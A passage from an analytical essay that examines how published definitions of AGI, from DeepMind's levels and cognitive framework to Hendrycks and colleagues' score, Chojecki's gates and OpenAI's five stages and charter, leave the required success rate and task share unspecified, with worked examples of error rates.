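Each row is a reasonable way to summarise ten attempts, but the paper contains no rule for choosing one, and two of its principles favour different rows. Under the principle that AGI should depend on potential and not on deployment, a system only has to demonstrate that it "can perform" the tasks at the required standard, which favours the best attempt or the median. The paper also calls for realistic tests that approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance", which favours a summary that reflects the zero, because users in deployment get that result too.

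The median is a poor choice if failures have serious consequences, because it would still be 90 if the system scored 0 on four attempts out of ten. Failures do lower the mean, but, as with Agents A and B earlier, the mean doesn't show their pattern, since a system that scored 81 every time would have the same mean.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a *Levels of AGI* co-author, later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). That study separates these properties by dividing the errors of AI models into a systematic part and a part that varies between attempts. DeepMind's newer cognitive framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that repeating a task can give "wildly different results", but treats this as uncertainty in the score.

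The assumption that adults perform steadily matters because real people have bad days. Comparing a system's worst attempt in ten with a person's only attempt is unfair to the system. A fair comparison would give everyone ten attempts and summarize them in the same way. If most skilled adults also failed completely about one time in ten, the system's zero might then not lower its rank. So even a percentile based on the worst attempt wouldn't guarantee reliability, because it would show only that the system's bad attempts are no worse than those of the people in the sample.

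### The separate levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues have a second scale, for how people and AI share the work. Its six autonomy levels are separate from the levels of AGI, and one of them, confusingly, is also called "Expert". For each one the authors list the kinds of AI that make it "possible" or "likely":

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
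| 0: No AI | The human does everything | – | – |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does subtasks | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
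| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | – | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence |

"Possible" and "likely" describe the authors' expectations about when people could successfully deploy and adopt each way of working. "Levels of AGI" gives no error rate for either word. A company that ran an Emerging AGI as a fully autonomous agent would be doing something the table doesn't list as likely, but it wouldn't break any condition of the scheme.

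*Levels of AGI* says that better AI "unlocks" the higher autonomy levels but doesn't determine which one people should use. A developer might build an Exceptional AGI and still, for safety reasons, allow it to act only as a consultant. That is sensible, and an error rate would be one of the main things to consider when choosing a level. The acceptable error rate also varies within a single level. The paper's examples of AI as a consultant include an entertainment recommender and a language model that summarises documents. A mistake in summarising a contract could do more harm than a bad recommendation, for example by exposing a firm to a lawsuit.

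The table sets higher performance levels for narrow systems than for general ones. Using AI as a consultant, for example, is likely with an Expert Narrow AI but also with an Emerging AGI, two levels lower. *Levels of AGI* explains that general systems perform unevenly, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can use it for those. The overall AGI level is therefore a weak guide to how much independence a system should have on a particular job, and a user would need its record on that job.

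Levels of AGI does set some conditions at the top autonomy level. It defines a fully autonomous AI as one that can act in line with human wishes without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. These conditions concern the quality of the AI's behaviour, but they don't specify how often it may act wrongly or fail to ask. Because nobody is checking the work, every such failure reaches the user, as in the SAE example when the driving software no longer had an attentive driver.

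Morris and colleagues come closest to connecting performance, autonomy and safety in a footnote to the January 2024 version. They write that fully autonomous cars might count as Level 4 narrow AI, which means driving better than 99% of drivers, but may have to be Superhuman before the public accepts them as safe. The footnote supports the idea that the required performance should depend on the stakes, but the autonomy table has no column for such a requirement.

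### Whether to fill in the numbers

When *Levels of AGI* first appeared, there was no agreed AGI benchmark to take a percentage of. The paper treated building one as too complex, and too dependent on views from other organisations and disciplines, to attempt there. If it had specified 90% anyway, people would probably have quoted the figure as though research supported it. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that capabilities vary so much between tasks and contexts that a single metric can hardly capture them.

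A single success rate for every task would be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. A 99% requirement would rate the median birdsong expert as not competent at birdsong, while a 70% requirement would accept a system that ruins three recipes in ten. DeepMind's percentiles have an advantage over any fixed pass mark because the success rate they require varies with the difficulty of each task and with what people have learned to expect from one another.

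Some uses of the levels don't need a sharp boundary. Shah and colleagues use Level 4, Exceptional AGI, to identify which future systems their safety research should prepare for, and that research would change little if the level began at 80% of tasks rather than 95%. They deal with mistakes separately and don't assume that a system at this level has stopped making them. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance. Their remedies include better capabilities, gradual deployment, automatic checks on the system's actions and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

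But Morris and colleagues wanted definitions that people could use to compare models, assess risks and give policymakers and regulators clear criteria. A regulator can't apply a rule about Competent AGI if the same test results could make a system Emerging, Competent or Expert, depending on the share of tasks required. Leaving that share open was reasonable in a first proposal in 2023. It is harder to defend in a revision almost two years later, although Morris and colleagues could fairly reply that the benchmark they were waiting for still didn't exist.

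The argument in *Levels of AGI* that a majority of tasks might be enough also depends on the remaining failures being obscure, but current AI often fails at ordinary tasks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, who was also the lead author of *Levels of AGI*, Altman and colleagues (2026) write that leading models perform at an expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They argue for measuring this unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks much the same. If failures are mixed in among successes like this, a user can't avoid them by staying away from exotic tasks, and a good average is less useful than it seems.

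In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality instead of DeepMind's two categories, narrow and general. According to Lassiter and Bent, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. Such a scale could recognize the breadth of the system that passed 75 tasks without anyone having to decide whether 75 is "most". It wouldn't settle how often the system must succeed at a task to have mastered it.

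*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) adds the missing conditions to the levels. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes the agent's worst result within each family. To hold a level, the agent must meet that level's threshold in every family and stay within limits on how far its results may degrade when the tests change slightly. A single badly designed set of tests can therefore keep a very capable system off a level, which is close to what Morris and colleagues wanted to avoid when they declined to require 100%.

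*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that abilities arrive unevenly, so there will be no clear point at which AGI is reached, and that policy should depend on specific high-stakes capabilities instead of an overall threshold. This is probably right for regulation, since a system could be dangerous in one area long before it was Competent at most things. A regulator would still need a success rate for each capability, because a model that completes a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts poses a different problem from one that completes it every time.

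The missing success rate seems the more serious of the two gaps. Morris and colleagues' list of open questions includes the task share, so a careful reader will know it still has to be supplied, but the list does not include the success rate. They suggest that developers describe a model's mixture of performance levels in its documentation, which would let readers apply whatever task share they preferred. If developers also reported the success rate on each kind of task and the number of attempts behind it, readers could tell System X from System Y.

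## AGI definitions that set a score or a pass mark

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed more quantitative definitions of AGI. Some produce a score out of 100, some set a threshold for every ability, and some count how many tasks on a list a system completes. These numbers make it easier to tell whether a system has passed, but most are averages over many different questions. Testers still largely decide how often a system must succeed at the same task.

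### A profile measured against educated adults

Google DeepMind followed its levels of AGI with a cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several basic faculties.

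Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population, whereas the reference group in the 2023 levels changes with the skill. The difference matters for specialist knowledge, which Burnell and colleagues include under memory. Most adults have never studied medicine, so a system could outperform 90% of the sample on medical questions and still know less than a typical nurse. However, using the same sample for every skill avoids having to decide who counts as skilled.

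The framework has no pass mark. Burnell and colleagues describe three example profiles but don't assign a level to any of them. A system below the median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses, one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it is probably still well under half. Most educated adults would therefore probably fail an AGI test that used this profile as its pass mark.

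Burnell and colleagues want testers to quantify the uncertainty caused by variation between runs, but their text of 16 March 2026 doesn't specify a number of runs or a measure of consistency. An erratic system would get a wider margin of error around its percentile, but its failures would count against it only by lowering its average. The profile may not be meant to show whether a system is dependable enough for a particular job. To determine that, they say it is "absolutely critical" to test the system on the actual work before deployment.

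### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do set a pass mark. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score systems from 0 to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI. Their ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones. Each broad ability is worth ten points:

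| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores, although OpenAI and its competitors had released much stronger models. Anyone can score a newer model, because the definition is a collection of task descriptions that people can grade by hand. Two graders may therefore reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

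The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower skills, most of them with their own tests. Science is tested with the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American students take in secondary school. A system gets both available points if it earns top marks in two of the three subjects, even if it fails the third. For induction, the graders rank the system against people on a set of visual puzzles. It gets half the points if it reaches the 50th percentile and all of them if it reaches the 90th.

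Hendrycks and colleagues describe a full score as that of a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the tested areas, so a typical well-educated adult wouldn't score 100%.

### Why a score of 100% allows mistakes

A system earns its points by reaching a pass mark, and the pass marks leave room for errors:

| Test | Pass mark | Mistakes still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical common sense (PIQA) | Over 85% correct | Almost 15 in 100 |
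| Questions about long documents (LongBench v2) | Over 55% correct | Almost 45 in 100 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | Over 95% correct | Almost 5 in 100 |
| Reading clock faces (ClockBench) | Over 80% correct | Almost 20 in 100 |
| Transcribing harder speech recordings (LibriSpeech) | Under 12.69% of words wrong | About one word in eight |

Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, so a strict grader could demand more. They don't say how much more, and a system only slightly above these marks could in principle score 100%. Suppose a job needed six skills in turn, and the system got each one right 90% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would finish the job without an error only 53% of the time.

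GPT-5's score of 57% combines full marks for mathematics with zero for storing long-term memories, so it isn't the share of tasks the model completes successfully. GPT-5 would have failed far less than 43% of the time on algebra homework, and almost every time it was expected to remember last week's conversation.

Once a system has passed a test, further improvement on that test doesn't raise its score. Going from 84% to 86% on PIQA can add two points, but going from 86% to 99.9% adds none, even though the second improvement would matter much more to someone relying on the answers.

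The word "reliably" appears once with a number. Hendrycks and colleagues award a point for "reliably solving" Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, and say that accuracy above 85% strongly suggests proficiency. A system could therefore count as reliable on this test while getting about one in seven schemas wrong.

Neither the main text nor the appendices require a system to repeat a task under the same conditions. The closest requirement is in the memory storage tests, where a system receives new information in one session and must recall it in another, often after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions, in case a developer has trained a model on the answers. These checks help show whether an ability lasts and is genuine, but a system could pass them once and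 fail the next time.

Hallucination, the invention of false information, affects the score mainly through four points under memory retrieval. To earn them, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without using a search engine. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned none of the four points. One further point, for reading long documents, depends partly on meeting a stricter limit of 1%.

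A system that failed on both counts and passed everything else would score 95%, but it wouldn't be an AGI, because that requires 100%. Hallucination can therefore keep a system from counting as an AGI while only slightly lowering its score, which is what people usually quote.

The 5% limit also doesn't require the system to answer a minimum number of questions. If the rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, a system could meet the limit by declining nearly all of them. It would lose points for general knowledge if it were that cautious on every topic, but it might be cautious only about the kind of obscure facts that SimpleQA tests, and many users would be happy with that.

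*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues also don't say whether prompted performance is enough. A system that solves a problem only after an expert has phrased it well may score the same as one that noticed the problem on its own. The paper does credit them with setting the ten abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the areas where its system excels.

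### Objections to adding up the points

An average can hide a complete failure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise uneven results. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, each member of the family is

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, in which a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the figure in the table) to 24%.

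These lower figures depend on how zero scores are handled. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one millionth and gets 16%. A replacement a million times smaller would give about 4%, and no measurement of GPT-5 could show which is right.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that the total could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% but can't store memories, which is a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The objection also doesn't affect their pass mark of 100%, because an average can reach 100% only if every ability does. It does apply to claims that a system is "57% of the way" to AGI.

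Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights as well. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. His illustrative weights, based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, give reasoning 14% and speed 6%. But they also give memory storage only 7%, so GPT-5's score would rise to about 64%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because nobody knows whether the human pattern holds for AI, which seems a fair defence until there is evidence either way.

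Reynolds also objects that a single test can miss changes over time. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, after its user has closed the session, and a test given today would record only the 70%. He wants testers to measure whether the profile stays the same when conditions change, whether the system retains what it has learned, and whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can correct itself.

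For the first of these, Reynolds calculates the correlation r between the original ten scores and the new ones, averages it over several changes in conditions, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (1 + r)/2. This index measures only whether the scores keep the same pattern relative to each other. If every score fell by half, r and the index would both still be 1. A reader who wants to know how often the system succeeds would need the scores from every session.

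### Gates set by the worst result

The levels in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, which Przemyslaw Chojecki published in December 2025, are gates that depend on an agent's worst results and not on an average across abilities. Chojecki calls a set of tests a battery, and the calculation has three steps:

1. The agent, π, gets a score between 0 and 1 on each task. Its battery score, S(π; B), is the average over the tasks in battery B and over random variations in the runs.
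2. Its score for a family of abilities f, such as reasoning, is its lowest result on any battery in that family: F_f(π) = inf F(π, B), where "inf" means the greatest lower bound, in practice the minimum. F can simply be the battery score S, or S with penalties for uncertainty and for using too many resources.
3. The agent is at level ℓ if F_f(π) ≥ θ_f,ℓ for every family, where θ_f,ℓ is the threshold. This must remain true when testers make controlled changes to the tests and their surroundings.

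Suppose an agent scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.61 on three batteries of reasoning tests, and the threshold is 0.80. Its average of 0.82 would pass, but its family score is 0.61, so it fails.

This is strict about weak areas but not about inconsistency across repeated attempts, because Chojecki averages the runs within each battery before taking the worst case across batteries. Agents A and B would therefore both score 0.80 on their ten tasks, even though A's results are steady and B's are scattered. A tester could choose a version of F that penalises scattered results, but Chojecki doesn't require it.

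*The Geometry of Benchmarks* gives no values for the thresholds or the tolerated degradation. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), from the previous month, sets default thresholds for nine required dimensions and leaves a tenth, physical embodiment, optional. At the level it calls "Full AGI", the thresholds range from 0.60 for self-revision to 0.90 for autonomy, generality and planning.

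Two lower-level conditions look more like reliability requirements. Level 1 requires a system to use at least three tools with a success rate of at least 60% when conditions change mildly. Level 2 requires it to keep at least 80% of its overall score for seven days, without human repairs, while things like software libraries and user interfaces change. A system whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.48 would meet the Level 2 condition, so the condition limits how far the score can fall but does not limit failures.

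Chojecki rescales each raw result r to (r − L)/(U − L), where L is a strong existing baseline and U is a target such as the performance of an expert team, so the 0.90 isn't a 90% success rate. If the raw result is a success rate, with L at 50% and U at 90%, a threshold of 0.80 means succeeding 82% of the time. With L at 80% and U at 99%, the same threshold means succeeding about 95% of the time. Chojecki wants testers to publish both reference points and keep them fixed for a period, which at least lets readers convert thresholds back to raw results.

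These numbers don't apply directly to the December levels. Level 2 was "Self-Improving AI" in November, but in December it was a broadly capable assistant with moderate autonomy and a short memory. The November scheme also combines its dimensions into an overall index, while the December scheme uses the test battery with the worst result.

Taking the minimum also means that a system that meets the threshold can fail because of small measurement errors. If a system's true score is exactly at the threshold on each of 20 batteries, each measured score is about equally likely to be slightly too high or too low, so the chance that none falls below the threshold is about one in a million. Confidence intervals, which Chojecki recommends in the November paper, would help if testers failed a system only when a score was clearly below the threshold.

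Nobody can run every possible battery to find an agent's worst result. *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) argues that a finite set of batteries can stand in for the rest if it covers the space of batteries densely enough. The argument assumes that an agent's scores on two batteries differ by at most a constant times the distance between the batteries. For a model with the jagged abilities described earlier, the constant would have to be very large, so the finite set would give only a weak guarantee about the rest.

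### Human reliability and eight tasks out of ten

Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Unlike most definitions, it names reliability explicitly. It uses human reliability as the standard, but that varies enormously between tasks. A pharmacist filling prescriptions makes far fewer mistakes than a commuter guessing when the bus will come. Marcus could argue that this is an advantage, since we expect different error rates for the two activities and a single figure would suit neither. Still, his definition describes what to measure without setting a pass mark. *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-wrote three years later, does set pass marks, but for separate abilities.

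At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without inventing any cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

The bet sets the task share at 80%, a number that Google DeepMind left open, but it is much less clear about the success rate. If a system writes 100 legal briefs and invents a case in one of them, a judge could pass it because it has shown 99 times that it can do the task, or fail it because they read the wording as requiring success every time. These readings correspond roughly to pass@k and pass^k, and the choice between them could decide who wins.

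The list is also harder than "human-level" suggests. Three of the tasks are to write books of Pulitzer quality, write screenplays of Oscar quality, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still need to do one of these three, which hardly any human could do. This is a strong objection to using the list as a definition of AGI. It is a weaker objection to the bet, which was about how far AI would get by a certain date, because success at very difficult tasks would be hard to dispute.

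### Surprising failures and a judge's choice of job

Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. He says a system reaches this threshold when it no longer fails in ways that would surprise us if a person had been given the same task. This standard allows for mistakes, since people make them too, but it rules out the strange failures of current AI, such as solving a hard equation and then miscounting the people in a photograph.

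Legg's standard depends on surprise, which is subjective. A teacher who has marked thousands of arithmetic tests is harder to surprise than someone who hasn't. But testers could make the standard fairly precise by first measuring how often people fail. Suppose adults misread a calendar 1% of the time. One mistake in 20 attempts would not be surprising. Such a person would make three or more mistakes in only about one in 1,000 sets of 20, so a system that made three would have failed in a surprising way. The standard would then cover how often a system fails as well as the way it fails. Testers would still have to choose how improbable a result must be before it counts as surprising.

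Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, proposed the Turing-AGI test around the start of 2026. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely on a computer, and gives it to either an AI system or a skilled professional. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then ask the candidate to take calls and respond to feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

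A job like that involves repeated attempts. An operator may take a hundred calls in a few days, so if a system mishandles one call in five, its errors are very likely to be noticed. A system that can't remember yesterday's training will also struggle, even if it scores well in mathematics. The developer can't prepare the system for a particular test because it doesn't know the job in advance. Ng's main complaint about fixed benchmarks is that they allow such preparation.

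Passing on one job is weak evidence of generality. A system that could do half of all remote jobs would have an even chance of passing on a randomly chosen job. If the judge picked five jobs independently, its chance of passing on all of them would be about 3%. Judges would have to agree on how many jobs to set and whether passing on four out of five is enough.

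## OpenAI's five stages and its charter definition: abilities named without a success rate

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale of five stages on the way to AGI: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. Each stage describes something an AI system can do, but the publicly known wording gives no score, percentile or success rate. The definition of AGI in the company's charter also gives none, though OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that definition into a contract.

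### Short labels and longer descriptions

OpenAI presented the stages at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made them public two days later, citing a company spokesperson.

The stages have short labels, which come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, and longer descriptions, which are Bloomberg's paraphrases. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* also lists the labels. According to Bloomberg, the spokesperson said OpenAI was at the first level and close to the second. Bloomberg's next sentence explains what a Reasoner is.

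| Stage | Short label | Longer description | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can converse with people | An activity |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools | A comparison person |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user | A duration |
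| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | A kind of output |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | A kind of output |

The two versions differ most at the fourth stage. A system that checks an engineer's calculations aids in invention without inventing anything itself. In early accounts, Quartz described AI that helps develop inventions, while The Decoder, an AI news site, described AI that makes them.

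On 23 July 2024 OpenAI posted on X that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). OpenAI does not seem to have published a fuller text since. The public wording gives no success rate, but OpenAI may have an internal version with stricter criteria.

### What each description gives a tester

A tester checking for a Reasoner would know to recruit people with doctorates, but the comparison depends heavily on the word "basic". People with doctorates might get 98% of basic problems right, so a system would need a very low error rate to match them. On hard problems the bar can be much lower. The video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* puts the average score of PhD-level scholars at around 60% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions. A system that scored 75% on GPQA and 90% on a basic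 test would beat the experts only on the hard questions.

The basic test counts under Bloomberg's description, so this system isn't a Reasoner. The short label omits both doctorates and basic problems, so a tester relying on it could use either test. Bloomberg's description also doesn't give the subject of the doctorate, which matters if the problems are in chemistry and the person studied history. It specifies that the person has no tools, but not whether the system may have any.

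The description of Agents contains the scale's only quantity, "several days", but a program can run for several days and accomplish nothing. Suppose an agent manages a user's bookings and payments for four days and takes 50 actions a day that matter. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, its chance of finishing without a mistake depends on its success rate per action:

| Success rate per action | Chance of 200 correct actions |
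|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

All three agents spend four days acting for the user. The maker of the video said he wouldn't trust an agent with his credit card unless it had 99.99% accuracy. If he meant accuracy per action, only the last agent would meet that standard. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the table is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. But a tester would still have to decide whether a repaired mistake counts, and how many unrepaired mistakes a four-day job may contain.

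It is also unclear whether the days are the system's or a human worker's. Bloomberg's wording refers to the time the system spends acting. A fast agent could do three days of human work in an hour, while a slow one could take three days over a job that a person would finish in a morning. Measurements of an AI system's time horizon avoid both problems by counting human working time and stating a success rate.

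The missing success rate may matter less for Innovators. If a system proposes 1,000 new battery materials and one works, the system might still be very useful to a laboratory that can test them cheaply. Pass@k suits this situation. But if each test takes a year and costs a million dollars, the same system is nearly useless.

The work of an organization is mostly repetition, such as running the payroll every month, so the fifth stage needs a measure closer to pass^k. The label also leaves the kind of organization unspecified, so it could mean a hospital or an online shop that sells one kind of T-shirt.

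### "Most" and "outperform" in the charter

In its charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Unlike most of the short labels, this definition sets a standard relative to human performance. But it gives no number for "most" or "outperform", so readers have to supply both.

"Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money they earn, though "economically valuable" suggests that money should matter. Suppose that 60% of working hours go to jobs that pay $20 an hour and 40% to jobs that pay $50, and that a system outperforms people at all of the first kind and none of the second. It outperforms people at 60% of the work measured by hours but only 37.5% measured by pay, so it isn't an AGI by the second measure.

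OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work that is economically valuable, such as nursing, building and cooking, whereas Google DeepMind's levels cover only non-physical tasks. A system without a robot body might therefore have to outperform people at nearly all office work to reach the charter's "most", depending on office work's share of the economy.

"Outperform" could mean making fewer mistakes, working faster or costing less. A human translator might produce 98 acceptable pages out of 100, while a system produces 95 in a few minutes for a hundredth of the price. A publisher with an editor on staff could reasonably say the system does the job better, but a court that needs every page of the evidence to be right would probably disagree. Even if only accuracy counts, the charter doesn't specify whether the system must beat the average worker or the best one, or by how much.

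The one probability in the charter is the chance that a project will succeed in building AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The charter gives no figure for how well the AGI would have to work.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a wording that doesn't mention work. A system could be smarter than most people and still be a poor employee, for instance because it forgets its instructions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that users should "reliably" be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks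 with the company's services, but he presents this as an aim for its products and gives no figure.

### The stages OpenAI says it has reached

OpenAI's clearest claim is about the second stage. At the July 2024 meeting, its leaders placed the company at the first stage. They also demonstrated a research project that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source, OpenAI thought showed some human-like reasoning. In September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. A few days later, on 18 September, Altman said o1 was taking the company to the beginning of the second stage. He added that this stage "enables level three relatively quickly", as reported in Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He had also called the model "still flawed, still limited".

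About two weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference, he was more definite. In a clip shown in the video, he says that OpenAI "clearly got to level two" with o1. As evidence, he says the model is very smart and can do impressive cognitive tasks, but he doesn't compare it with people who have doctorates.

The video's maker thought the claim was bold but defensible, because it had become easier to write a reasoning test that o1 would pass and an educated adult would fail than the reverse. He had written a test on which models did worse than people. He also mentioned SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, of which o1-preview solved 7.7%, but he thought these were better suited to testing an Innovator. The dispute was mainly about which test to use, so more data on o1 wouldn't have settled it.

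OpenAI's leaders seem to have been less explicit about the third stage. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's January 2025 prediction that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That supports Altman's forecast that agents would follow quickly from reasoning models. But the figure measures running time, like the "several days" in the stage's description, so failed runs count as much as successful ones.

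In the same publication, OpenAI announces that it has reached a different goal, an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the description of Agents, this definition gives task length in human working time. It doesn't include a required success rate, but OpenAI did measure success, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several ranges of difficulty.

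These measurements include successes that involved human help, which affects what they show about the intern. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that agents still need significant steering. Human interns need steering too, so the word "intern" still fits, but such a system would be hard to describe as "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense.

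The other is that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 60 tasks out of 100 clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would then be unclear whether the system had met a pass mark of 70%. OpenAI describes its measurement efforts as preliminary, and it deserves credit for publishing the interventions alongside the successes.

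Altman came close to claiming the fourth stage with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. At a preview for customers, he said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "very AGI-like" (Axios, 2026). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model also helped to improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. One such result is enough if an Innovator only has to be able to aid in invention, but it wouldn't show how often the model's new ideas are right.

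Altman has spoken more loosely about AGI itself. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then a few days later called this a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In August 2026 he expected OpenAI to declare internally by December that it had achieved AGI, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

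### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For almost seven years, a declaration of AGI could have taken valuable rights away from Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to the company. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, its board had the power to determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences excluded such a system.

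OpenAI and Microsoft later adopted a numerical criterion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

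Profits of $100 billion are easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor guide to ability. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profits could collapse without its systems getting any worse. A mediocre system with a billion paying users could also earn more than an excellent one that few people could afford. Since the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, someone might have had to forecast the earnings of a product that had barely gone on sale.

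In October 2025 the companies added a referee. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on the result:

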